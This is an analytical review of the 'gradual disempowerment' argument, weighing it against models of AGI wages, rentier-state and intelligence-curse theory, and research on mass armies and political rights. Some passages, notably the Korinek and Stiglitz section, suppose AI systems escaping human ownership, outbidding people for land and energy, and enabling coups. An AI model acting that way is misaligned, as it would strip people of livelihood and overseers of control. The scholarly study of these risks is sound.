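Korinek and Stiglitz had already discussed ownership in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), which became a book chapter in 2018. They assume that machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, so only the total of the two matters.

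Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and income is split equally between the two. With 100 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 100 and the workers receive 50. Adding 300 machine workers doubles output to 200 but halves the wage of each worker, human or machine, so the humans receive 25. If investors respond by raising capital to 400, output reaches 400 and the humans again receive 50, but their share of income has fallen from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. As machines and capital continue to grow together, that share tends to zero while the wage stays the same. Korinek and Stiglitz remark that this would not be too bad for workers, provided they care only about their absolute income.

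The result changes if the other input is land. Nobody can build more of it, so nothing brings the wage back up. With 100 units of land, 100 people and 9,900 machine workers, output is 1,000, of which landowners collect 500 and human workers collect 5. Output has grown tenfold, but human workers have lost nine tenths of their income. Absolute disempowerment can therefore happen without any hostile machine.

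Korinek and Stiglitz also propose taxing land to compensate workers. Landowners have gained far more than workers have lost, and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. In the example, a tax of 45 on the landowners' 500 would give workers back everything they lost. But Korinek and Stiglitz leave the politics of redistribution outside the scope of their paper and say it may be an even more difficult question.

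In their last section they drop the assumption that people own the machines. If AI systems became much more intelligent than people, they write, people might be no more able to assert ownership over them than a two-year-old could against adults. The systems would then spend money for themselves, buying energy, silicon and aluminium to make more systems. Technical progress keeps making AI systems cheaper to produce, while a human still needs about as much food and space as before. At first people gain from trading with the machines. Later the machines outbid them for land and energy, and the human population shrinks, perhaps because people decide they can't afford children rather than because anyone starves.

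The suggested protection is to stop people from selling their land and energy rights, which would create what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". They expect people would otherwise be tempted to sell, because machines could be more patient and earn more from the same resources.

### What a replaceable worker earns

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any human work and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food and security are plausible bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

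The number of human workers is limited, so if people alone did some bottleneck task, that task would hold back everything else. Machines therefore come to do some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves. If an hour of a nurse's work can be done with an hour of computing worth 30 dollars of other goods, the nurse earns 30 dollars an hour, even after the economy has grown a hundredfold. A performer whose work no machine does earns less than it would cost to replace him with one, since otherwise somebody would do so.

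The labour share then tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers, so eight billion brains still have far more computing power than the machines. But he also cites a long-run estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> for computers, at which point human brains would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total.

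Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what they did before it. A competitive economy already allocates resources efficiently, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone. This proof requires labour and computing to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid the AGI economy for it, and the workers may end up poorer than before AGI. Restrepo acknowledges this gap, but replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This reply assumes that ownership is widely shared, but many people own no land.

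A preference for human company might slow the fall in labour's share of income. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest and judge, that a society could reserve for people, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. The economist Tom Cunningham is sceptical in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, because people who used to hire local tailors, musicians and furniture-makers switched to catalogues and recordings. He cites an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on whether labour is a luxury in the long run. If people do pay extra for human service, human incomes hold up better, but machines still produce more and more of everything else.

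### What the disempowerment paper borrowed

Kulveit and colleagues repeat much of this and credit their sources for a good part of it. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter for the claim that AI differs from earlier technology because it could replace human thought across the board. They also say that Korinek and Suh's simulations inspired their chart, in which wages grow at first and collapse before full automation. The distinction between falling shares and falling living standards is also in the economics, though not under the names "relative" and "absolute disempowerment".

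Kulveit and colleagues give the older work less credit on one important point. They cite the same 2018 chapter as an example of a debate that often focuses on power concentrating among a few humans, and add that power could also pass to AI systems. But the chapter's final section already describes machines that own themselves, consume resources and price people out of land and energy. The older work therefore meets all three tests for repackaging on the claim that people could lose the means to live in a booming economy. It describes the mechanism, makes the prediction and covers the case where machines can do everything.

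Other parts have no counterpart in these models. All three treat the supply of human skills as fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace, so that human ability declines before the machines are ready. They also worry about AI systems choosing suppliers, investments and staff. In a standard model, a firm maximises profit no matter who makes its decisions, so handing them to a machine can affect only its profit.

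The largest difference concerns the consequences of workers no longer being needed. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. He raises this as a problem of meaning and purpose. In the disempowerment argument, it is a problem of power, because people cannot usefully threaten to strike if their absence doesn't matter. Cunningham writes that economists would find it fairly orthodox to think that political structures depend on economic ones, but neither he nor the other economists discussed here model that dependence.

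### Kulveit's objections and the replies

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, the disempowerment paper's first author, argued that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading. He objected that its most important assumptions are so ordinary that nobody states them. The models assume that consumers are human, that people's preferences are fairly stable, that someone enforces property rights, and that capital, which people own, is clearly distinct from labour, which they perform.

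One reader replied by asking which conclusions would change, since explosive growth and a falling labour share, for example, do not seem to depend on whether some consumers are machines. This is a good reply for those two predictions, and in any case Korinek and Stiglitz had modelled machine consumers nine years earlier. It works less well for the claim that society gets richer. If AI systems own much of the computing power and spend the income on themselves, total income can rise sharply without most of it reaching people.

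The distinction between capital and labour matters for who receives the income from AI, but it matters less than Kulveit suggests, at least for wages. He is right that AI systems can be copied like capital but make decisions and learn like labour, and he notes that slavery blurred the same distinction. But Korinek and Stiglitz model machines as labour, Restrepo models them as computing power, and in both models human labour's share of income goes to zero.

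Kulveit compares people's preferences to those of a five-year-old among adults, whose parents can easily change what she wants, sometimes just by pointing out consequences. He acknowledges that economists have studied how families shape children's preferences, but says this work rarely influences models of AGI. The replies to him offered little against this. Unstable preferences would undermine the idea that consumers steer an economy by choosing what to buy, though they would not change the arithmetic of wages.

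Kulveit also objects to a popular argument from comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time from her legal work. By the same reasoning, people should find work even if AI does everything better. But suppose anyone can run another copy of the lawyer for a dollar an hour, and the copy types twice as fast as the secretary. His work is then worth at most 50 cents an hour. Kulveit adds that at such a low value, the trouble of dealing with a slow human could alone make him unemployable.

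Economists who take copying seriously already agree with much of this. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, and he explains that comparative advantage does not require a very large trading partner to specialise. His model also shows that if machine labour is that cheap, many goods will be cheap too, so 50 cents may buy a lot. The secretary is still in trouble if he needs things that stay expensive, such as housing, or if nobody will hire him. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that trade can benefit him, but not that he can live on what he earns.

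Kulveit supports his general complaint with a calculation. If a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and an error in any one could reverse the result, the forecast has only a 0.6 per cent chance of holding. This treats every assumption as independent and decisive. The reader's question about machine consumers shows that some predictions do not depend on every assumption, so one has to check each assumption against each conclusion.

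Property rights fare badly under that check. Kulveit names two examples of what is wrong. One is Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which forecasts modest gains over a decade. The other is Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell argues that inequality used to be limited because workers became scarcer and wages rose as the rich accumulated machines. Once machines can run without workers, that limit disappears, and families who save more or invest better pull away from the rest for ever. A fortune growing at 5 per cent a year doubles relative to one growing at 4 per cent about every 72 years. Trammell proposes a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

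Kulveit put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold on the default path at around one in a hundred, but he gave no derivation, so the number deserves little weight. Trammell's essay does assume, however, that owners keep their property titles for generations, and its remedy depends on governments being willing to tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz also rely on secure property rights, conceding in a footnote that their protected human holdings assume machines will not use their power to cancel those rights. Economists have thus shown fairly convincingly that people could live well on rents, dividends or public payments after wages stop mattering, but not why a state that no longer needs those people's work would keep protecting their titles or sending the payments.

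## Taxation, representation and the rentier state

According to a standard explanation in political science, rulers protect property and listen to its owners because they want to tax them. If that is right, a government with another source of money has less reason to do either. Oil has given many governments such a source, so researchers have tested the theory on decades of data, though they still disagree about the results.

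### The fiscal contract

In the theory of the fiscal contract, a ruler needs revenue but would rather not share power. He can send soldiers to take the money, but he has to pay the soldiers, and people hide their wealth or move it abroad. Beyond some point, he does better to offer taxpayers a say in how much he collects and how he spends it, in return for their paying without resistance.

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government*, argued that rulers offer the best terms to people who can move their wealth out of reach of taxation. Unlike land, merchandise can be moved before the tax collector arrives, which gives its owner bargaining power.

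Suppose a landowner and a merchant each have an income of 100. Seizing the landowner's whole harvest costs the ruler 10, so he nets 90. The merchant hides most of his goods, so the ruler nets only 15 from him. But if the merchant gets a vote on spending, he will willingly pay 40 towards a navy that protects his ships. The navy costs 15, so the ruler nets 25 instead of 15. He has no reason to offer the landowner the same deal, because even if the landowner handed over all 100, the ruler would net 85 after paying for the navy, which is less than the 90 he gets by seizing the harvest.

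Levi (1988), in *Of Rule and Revenue*, called taxpayers' behaviour under such a bargain "quasi-voluntary compliance". The state punishes evaders, but most people pay without having to be punished, provided they think the ruler is keeping the bargain and their neighbours are paying too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Levi for the point that even tax collection depends on widespread willing compliance.

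The ruler may still take the money and break his word. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained lasting control over taxation and had just shown that it could replace a king. Lenders came to trust the government, and its debt rose from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697. (Economic historians still argue about how much of this the constitution explains, since England was also at war.)

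A ruler also needs an organisation that can collect what people have agreed to pay. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats a state's capacity to raise revenue, enforce law and carry out its decisions as something governments invest in. A government decides whether to build tax offices and courts that its opponents may later control. It builds more if it expects the revenue to pay for something everyone wants, such as defence, and less if it expects the next government to spend the money on its own supporters.

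Suppose a new tax office costs 60 and lets the government collect another tenth of people's income. The office is worth building if people earn 1,000, because it brings in 100, but not if they earn 500, because it then brings in only 50. A 2010 follow-up paper by Besley and Persson adds dependence on natural resources to the conditions that discourage such investment. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) extends the reasoning to foreign aid. Aid can save a weak state from collapse but also relieve its leaders of the pressure to build a better one, even if the donors mean well.

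### Living on oil

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea of the rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He defined such states by the payments they receive directly from foreigners, above all for oil. Most of his essay was about industrial development, but he ended by remarking that a government can more easily bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents when it doesn't depend on taxpayers. Later writers, including contributors to Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987), reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

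Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated several ways in which oil might keep an autocrat in power:

- **Low taxes.** People who pay little have less reason to ask what the government does with its money.
- **Patronage.** The ruler buys support with public jobs, subsidies and contracts.
- **Repression.** He can pay for a larger police force and army.

Ross also considered a fourth possibility, that oil makes a country rich without the changes in education and work that usually go with democracy.

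The fiscal contract alone does not imply any of this. If the ruler in the example also had an oil well that earned him 500, the merchant's offer would still leave him 10 better off than seizure, so he would still accept it if he wanted only money. The theory can explain a refusal only if it includes some drawback to sharing power. For instance, the merchants might use their vote to ask about the oil money as well, and he would not risk 500 to gain 10. This explains why a ruler with oil might refuse to create a parliament, but the implications for a country that already has one are less clear.

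In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), Terry Lynn Karl argued that Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades because oil revenue let rival parties share out benefits without taxing anyone heavily. She also argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, so countries that depend on oil revenue tend to resemble one another unless they built a capable state before the oil arrived.

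### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues briefly apply the theory to AI. Most governments depend on their citizens' taxes and therefore gain when those citizens are skilled and productive. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate most of the revenue, and a government will gain less from schools or human innovation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that we "might begin to lose" one of the main drivers of democracy. In their executive summary, they predict more confidently that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

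Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine rely much more heavily on the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. The title refers to states and companies losing the incentive to invest in people when AI can do the work they need. In their account, powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and because people can help or threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason. A common reply is that some jobs will always need humans because, for example, parents will want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want them, but a government that doesn't need educated taxpayers has no incentive to fund the schools.

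Drago and Laine also propose a warning sign. They write that the curse is taking hold when other states' revenue starts to look like that of Norway, where oil provides about 30 per cent, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75 per cent. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway is a healthy democracy and would still trigger the warning, so the sign would need a higher threshold or some measure of how well the country's institutions work.

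The table compares an oil state with a state in which AI has replaced nearly all human work.

| | Oil state | State after near-total automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main revenue | Oil, mostly sold abroad | Taxes on AI companies, or profits from owning them |
| What most people could pay in tax | A share of their wages, if the ruler wanted it | Very little, unless they own capital |
| Whether the income can leave the country | No, because the oil field can't move | To some extent |
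| Who runs the offices and the army | People, some of them foreign | Perhaps machines |
| How long the income lasts | Until the oil or the demand for it runs out | Indefinitely, according to Drago and Laine |

Rentier-state theory covers the first row but not the second. Oil gives the ruler a new income but leaves the merchant's 100 where it was. Automation could also take away the 100. The merchant would then have nothing to offer, so even a ruler willing to share power in return for revenue could not make a deal. Drago and Laine partly recognize this difference when they write that people in oil states could do things worth taxing, but their rulers have no reason to help them do so.

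The two cases also differ in state capacity. Smith and Waldner list weak bureaucratic institutions among the supposed effects of oil, which the fiscal contract explains, because a ruler who doesn't collect taxes never needs to find out who earns what. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have nearly the opposite effect, making administration more efficient, reducing petty corruption and raising tax revenue. A government might then be very good at carrying out decisions and have little reason to consult anyone about them. The fiscal contract linked competent government with representation because rulers needed taxpayers' help to raise money. Neither an oil state nor a medieval kingdom shows how a state would behave if it could buy that competence.

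### Thirty years of data, or two hundred

Ross's 2001 study used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later, adjusting for income and several other differences. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than it would have without the oil.

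This design has a serious weakness. Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways, and some of these differences could explain both their reliance on oil and their politics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past. If oil hurts democracy, Venezuela should become less democratic as its oil income rises. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data from 1800 to 2006. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only 8 countries, moved together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

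Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced a barrel before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than 100 dollars' worth per person. They also pointed out that comparing each oil state only with its own past doesn't show what would have happened without oil. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but more slowly than other countries.

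Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved from autocracy to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries that were not oil producers made this transition more than twice as often as producers, and five times as often if only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil per person count as producers. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, they found a resource curse after that date.

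The size of the effect depends on which year Andersen and Ross choose for the break. They measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and oil income in standard deviations of about 2,600 dollars per person. One standard deviation more oil income lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point if the break is in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. In the oil producers after 1984, oil alone explains about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross consider this substantial, and they argue that their models understate the effect because it should appear only in autocracies. Even so, oil income alone is a poor predictor of how a country's politics will change.

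Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general resource curse. Oil producers in Latin America have become democracies since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have remained autocracies and outcomes in Africa and Southeast Asia have been mixed. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner think the curse, if it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

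Smith and Waldner suspect survivorship bias even there. Oil helped small states such as Qatar become and remain separate countries, while many small sheikhdoms without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours. Nobody can observe whether those sheikhdoms would have become democracies if they had stayed independent, so the oil monarchies lack a fair comparison. After Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, the evidence for a curse disappears.

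Others read the literature more favourably. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review by Ross (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2014) pooled the results of 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied by region. But pooling results does not correct a flaw that the studies share, and Smith and Waldner think very few of them deal credibly with the possibility that politics affects oil production as well as being affected by it.

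Neither side of this dispute claims that oil undermines existing democracies, and that matters more for the AI argument than which side is right. Andersen and Ross report that in other studies oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. Smith and Waldner think it may even have helped some new democracies survive. Kulveit and colleagues, however, worry about existing democracies, where a state that needs its taxpayers less would lose less by taking back their rights. Studies of oil offer little support for that prediction. They fit better with the prediction that autocracies will last longer once they can rely on AI for revenue.

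### Do taxpayers demand more?

Cross-country comparisons can't easily separate the channels, but experimenters can test the first one, that people who pay taxes watch their government more closely. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran a public-awareness campaign with 1,863 people in the Indonesian district of Blora, leading some to think of the district's revenue as taxes and others as a windfall. Those who thought of it as taxes were more eager to monitor the budget and more willing to act against the incumbent. Most of the difference went away once people had better information about government spending.

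*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied tax collection in a large Congolese city. The government sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, where most people had never been asked for a formal tax. The share who paid property tax rose from almost zero to about 12 per cent. Residents of those neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third.

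De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019) reached a contrary result, stated in the title of their paper, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda*. One way to reconcile the three studies is that a visit from a tax collector makes people more politically active, whereas hearing that some public money came from taxes may not. If so, citizens who stop paying taxes could become less active, but good public information might partly make up for this.

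These experiments changed what citizens knew or paid, but not how much a ruler needed his citizens, which is the part of the theory that the disempowerment argument relies on most. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) came closer to testing that part. It compared Brazilian towns just above and just below the population thresholds at which federal funding rises, since such towns are otherwise much alike. The towns with more money had more corruption and less qualified candidates for mayor. But they kept their elections, so the study supports a claim about worse government, which is weaker than a claim about lost political rights.

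### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway looks like the best counterexample to the intelligence curse. Its oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, more than 300,000 dollars per person, and its democracy is healthy. Drago and Laine explain this by timing. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that when oil was found, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. This agrees with Karl and with a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite. In that study, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

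The explanation is plausible, but by Drago and Laine's own figures about 70 per cent of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not whether it could do without its taxpayers. Timor-Leste is a stronger case on that question because it has held competitive elections since independence in 2002 while relying mostly on petroleum revenue. However, it is a young state, and people still staff its government.

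Rentier-state theorists disagree about what rulers, such as the Gulf monarchs, do with resource income. Some expect them to buy peace with generous welfare, while others expect them to neglect the population and keep the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) describes Oman as an example of the first and Equatorial Guinea as an example of the second. Both countries had natural-resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s.

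| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

The figures are for child mortality in Oman and infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. People in both countries had little political influence, but in Equatorial Guinea most of them also remained extremely poor, which comes close to absolute disempowerment. A theory based only on revenue can't explain the difference, because the two states had nearly the same revenue.

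Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers would prefer to share as little as possible, but pay for hospitals and schools when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this for Oman and give three reasons why it won't protect people from the intelligence curse. The ruler still has no economic reason to care about his people. He can return to repression whenever the threat fades. AI surveillance and cheap drones may also let him detect and defeat almost any revolt.

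The first two reasons apply equally to the sultans of Oman, under whom the improvements lasted for four decades. The third reason matters most, and it has nothing to do with taxes. Judging by Oman, people might live quite well if AI paid a ruler's bills but they could still threaten to overthrow him.

### Who owns the income, and who does the work

Unlike an oil field, an AI company can at least move its profits abroad, for example by booking them in Ireland. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, this puts the company in the position of the merchant, who can threaten to leave and has a good claim to influence. The fiscal contract would still operate, but between governments and the owners of AI. That outcome is closer to the concentration of power among a few people that Davidson expects than to everyone losing power. However, data centres and power stations are harder to move than profits, so a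 government could tax the ones on its territory and behave more like an oil monarch.

Many countries will host neither the AI companies nor much of their equipment. If automation destroys their income tax revenue and they can't tax foreign AI firms, they will have no rent to replace it. Their governments would be short of money, which is almost the reverse of the rentier state's problem. They might want to bargain with their citizens over taxes as much as ever, but the citizens might have nothing to pay with.

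Who owns the profits also matters. Andersen and Ross think the curse appeared around 1980 because governments had begun to receive more of the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts, and by one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this shift caused the change in politics. If they are right, a boom in AI profits need not produce a rentier state as long as the profits stay in private hands. The obvious economic remedy, taxing those profits heavily to support people who have lost their wages, is then a possible political risk because it would bring governments closer to the oil model.

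The third difference is that oil states still run on human work, much of it done by foreigners. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population. These states depend on them completely, yet the foreigners have almost no political influence, because the government can send any of them home and hire someone else. This is a problem for the idea of implicit alignment, which treats the need for human labour as a source of influence. Evidently, that need gives people influence only if those particular people are hard to replace or expel. Many workers in other countries have the vote and the right to stay, but their importance to the economy may protect those rights less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

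Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* argues that incentives win in the long run. It cites the historian Ian Morris on how farming pushed almost every society that adopted it towards hierarchy and patriarchy. The spread of farming is a better precedent than oil for a change that affects every country at once, but it took many generations, and rulers still needed people to work the land. Even the most hierarchical farming societies also needed men to fight for them, as every oil monarchy does, and the fiscal contract doesn't explain what rulers have had to concede to those men.

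## War, mass armies and political rights

Bellicist theory holds that political rights came from concessions rulers made to the people who fought and paid for their wars. Of the older theories of the state, it comes closest to the disempowerment argument, because some scholars in this tradition already use technology to explain why rulers need many people in some centuries and few in others.

### Tilly's account

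The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of this argument in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A ruler in early modern Europe has rivals who will take his land if he is weak. Armies are getting more expensive, so he demands money, food and men from his subjects. When they resist, he sends soldiers to collect, and the soldiers cost money too. *Blood and Debt* (Centeno 1997) calls this loop the "extraction-coercion cycle", a term from the political scientist Samuel Finer. The new tax offices outlast the war, so the state starts the next war stronger.

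Rulers granted rights because, as in the fiscal contract, they often found bargaining easier than force. They recognised assemblies, heard petitions and, much later, paid pensions, and in return people put up with taxes and the draft. Tilly stressed that nobody had planned the result. Rulers wanted to win wars, and the institutions of the modern state were largely by-products. Kulveit and colleagues cite his book for the claim that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service.

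A ruler with enough money could once avoid much of this bargaining by hiring foreign soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century, and more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in some battles of the Thirty Years War. These soldiers could ask for pay but had no claim to a say in Dutch or Swedish politics. When armies grew too large to hire, states had to recruit their own people. The idea that fighters earn political standing goes back at least to the fifth century BC, when an Athenian pamphleteer who disliked democracy conceded that the poor deserved their share of power because they rowed the city's warships.

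The historical record fits this idea only loosely. Japan made conscription universal in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. Russia made conscription universal in 1874 and remained an autocracy for decades. In the United States, most white men could vote long before the draft of 1917. A mass army is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for voting rights, though it may still strengthen the position of people asking for them.

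### Latin America's wars

Latin America's new states fought often in the nineteenth century, but Centeno found that they mostly did not become strong, contrary to the theory that war builds states. Chile and Brazil never collected half as much revenue per person as Britain. At least two thirds of their revenue came from customs duties, compared with about a third in Britain. Customs duties are easy to collect because a few officials at a port can tax a country's whole foreign trade. Governments that could borrow abroad or tax commodity exports did not need to send tax collectors into the countryside.

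Centeno concluded that war builds a state only if the government has no easier source of money, already has some working administration, and has the support of enough powerful local people. Spain's Habsburg kings fought constantly, but they could rely on American silver and loans from willing bankers instead of tightening their control over their provinces. Centeno's argument resembles the theory of the rentier state, and it suggests that a government with a large income from AI could fight a war without asking its people for much.

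Schenoni (2025), in *Beyond Colonialism*, disputes the Latin American exception. Half of the states at war were in default or under naval blockade, so many could hardly have relied on loans and customs duties. Their currencies lost about 20 per cent of their value on average during military disputes, which passed the cost on to the population. Coups and civil wars became two to three times more likely in wartime. Defeated states collected less revenue and built fewer railways than victors for more than two decades. Schenoni estimates that if Paraguay had not been defeated in the 1860s, it would have been collecting three times as much revenue two decades after the war.

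If Schenoni is right, war did build states in Latin America, at least on the winning side. But his evidence concerns how strong states became, not whether they included ordinary people in politics. A government that lets its currency collapse takes people's money without asking them, and in his account rebellion and repression followed. In a 2002 book with the same main title as his article, Centeno argued that war in the region did not foster democratic citizenship either. War seems to give ordinary people influence only when their ruler can't get what he needs more easily by other means.

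### Railways and missiles

Onorato and colleagues (2014) asked why armies grew so large and then shrank. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the surrounding farmland, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways, which France first used on a large scale in its Italian campaign of 1859, could keep millions of soldiers supplied. In the late twentieth century, guided weapons let governments destroy distant targets without sending many soldiers near them.

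To test this explanation, Onorato and colleagues collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives averages for the years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Soldiers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

After 1859 the share of the population in the military was about 2 percentage points higher, and after 1970 it fell by about the same amount. Nationalism made less difference than political scientists often suppose. Revolutionary France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, but the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's at its height. Literacy, used here as a rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive.

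The result for railways is fairly solid, and a broader sample of 60 countries mostly supports it. The result for missiles is weaker, as Onorato and colleagues acknowledge. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the effect disappears without the two world wars. Onorato and colleagues also found that countries with more railways were more likely to adopt universal conscription, but not that countries with cruise missiles were more likely to abandon it.

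Their paper explains the size of armies and relies mostly on earlier work for the link between armies and rights. In their statistics, democracy is a possible cause of mobilisation, and democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform. This fits the idea of a bargain, since people may fight more willingly for a state that gives them a say. But it does not show that large armies led states to extend the vote.

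There is better evidence that mass armies made the rich pay more tax. Scheve and Stasavage argued in earlier papers that when a government drafts poor people's sons, low taxes on people who profit from the war become hard to defend. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), a study of inheritance taxes since 1816, found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised the rates and little evidence that extending the vote did. For this one tax, what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment seems to have mattered more than explicit alignment.

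### From soldiers to everyone else

Suppose that winning a war is worth 100 to a ruler, leaving aside what the armies cost. A small professional army gives him an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. A mass army would win four times in five, which is worth 80, but the men will fight only if they get the vote. Granting it would lead to policies he dislikes, which reduces his gain by 20. The remaining 60 is still more than 50, so he grants the vote. If guided weapons later let the small army win four times in five too, that army is worth 80 to him without any concessions, so a ruler who had not already granted the vote would not grant it.

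A ruler who has already granted the vote could gain 20 by cancelling it. But the voters also work in his factories and pay his taxes. If they would respond with a strike that makes him lose 50, he does not cancel it. If AI does their work, he loses almost nothing from a strike, and cancelling the vote becomes worthwhile.

Mass-army research covers the ruler's choice between the two armies, while the disempowerment argument also covers workers losing the power to hurt him by striking. In both, technology changes how many people a state needs, and people lose leverage when it needs fewer of them. So on the first test, the claim that military automation could weaken citizens largely restates or applies an existing theory. The two differ only on the third test, because missiles reduced the need for infantry but not for police, engineers or taxpayers, whereas the disempowerment argument concerns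 a state that can do without all of them. AI could also replace the soldiers a ruler uses against his own people, which Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats as the most worrying possibility.

### Competition between states

In Tilly's account, rulers make concessions because their subjects can resist. Rights might also spread because states without them lose to their rivals. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) argues that competition between states selects for the forms of internal organisation that technology makes effective. "Anarchy" is the usual term in international relations for the absence of any government above states. A state that organises itself badly for the technology of its time risks defeat or decline, and others copy the states that do well.

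If mass participation made industrial states stronger, competition between states would have favoured it whatever rulers or citizens thought of it. Once machines do the work, the same competition could favour states that involve their citizens less. This is a reason to accept claim 3 even if no ruler wants to be rid of his people, since a government that wants to keep citizens involved may be overtaken by rivals that don't.

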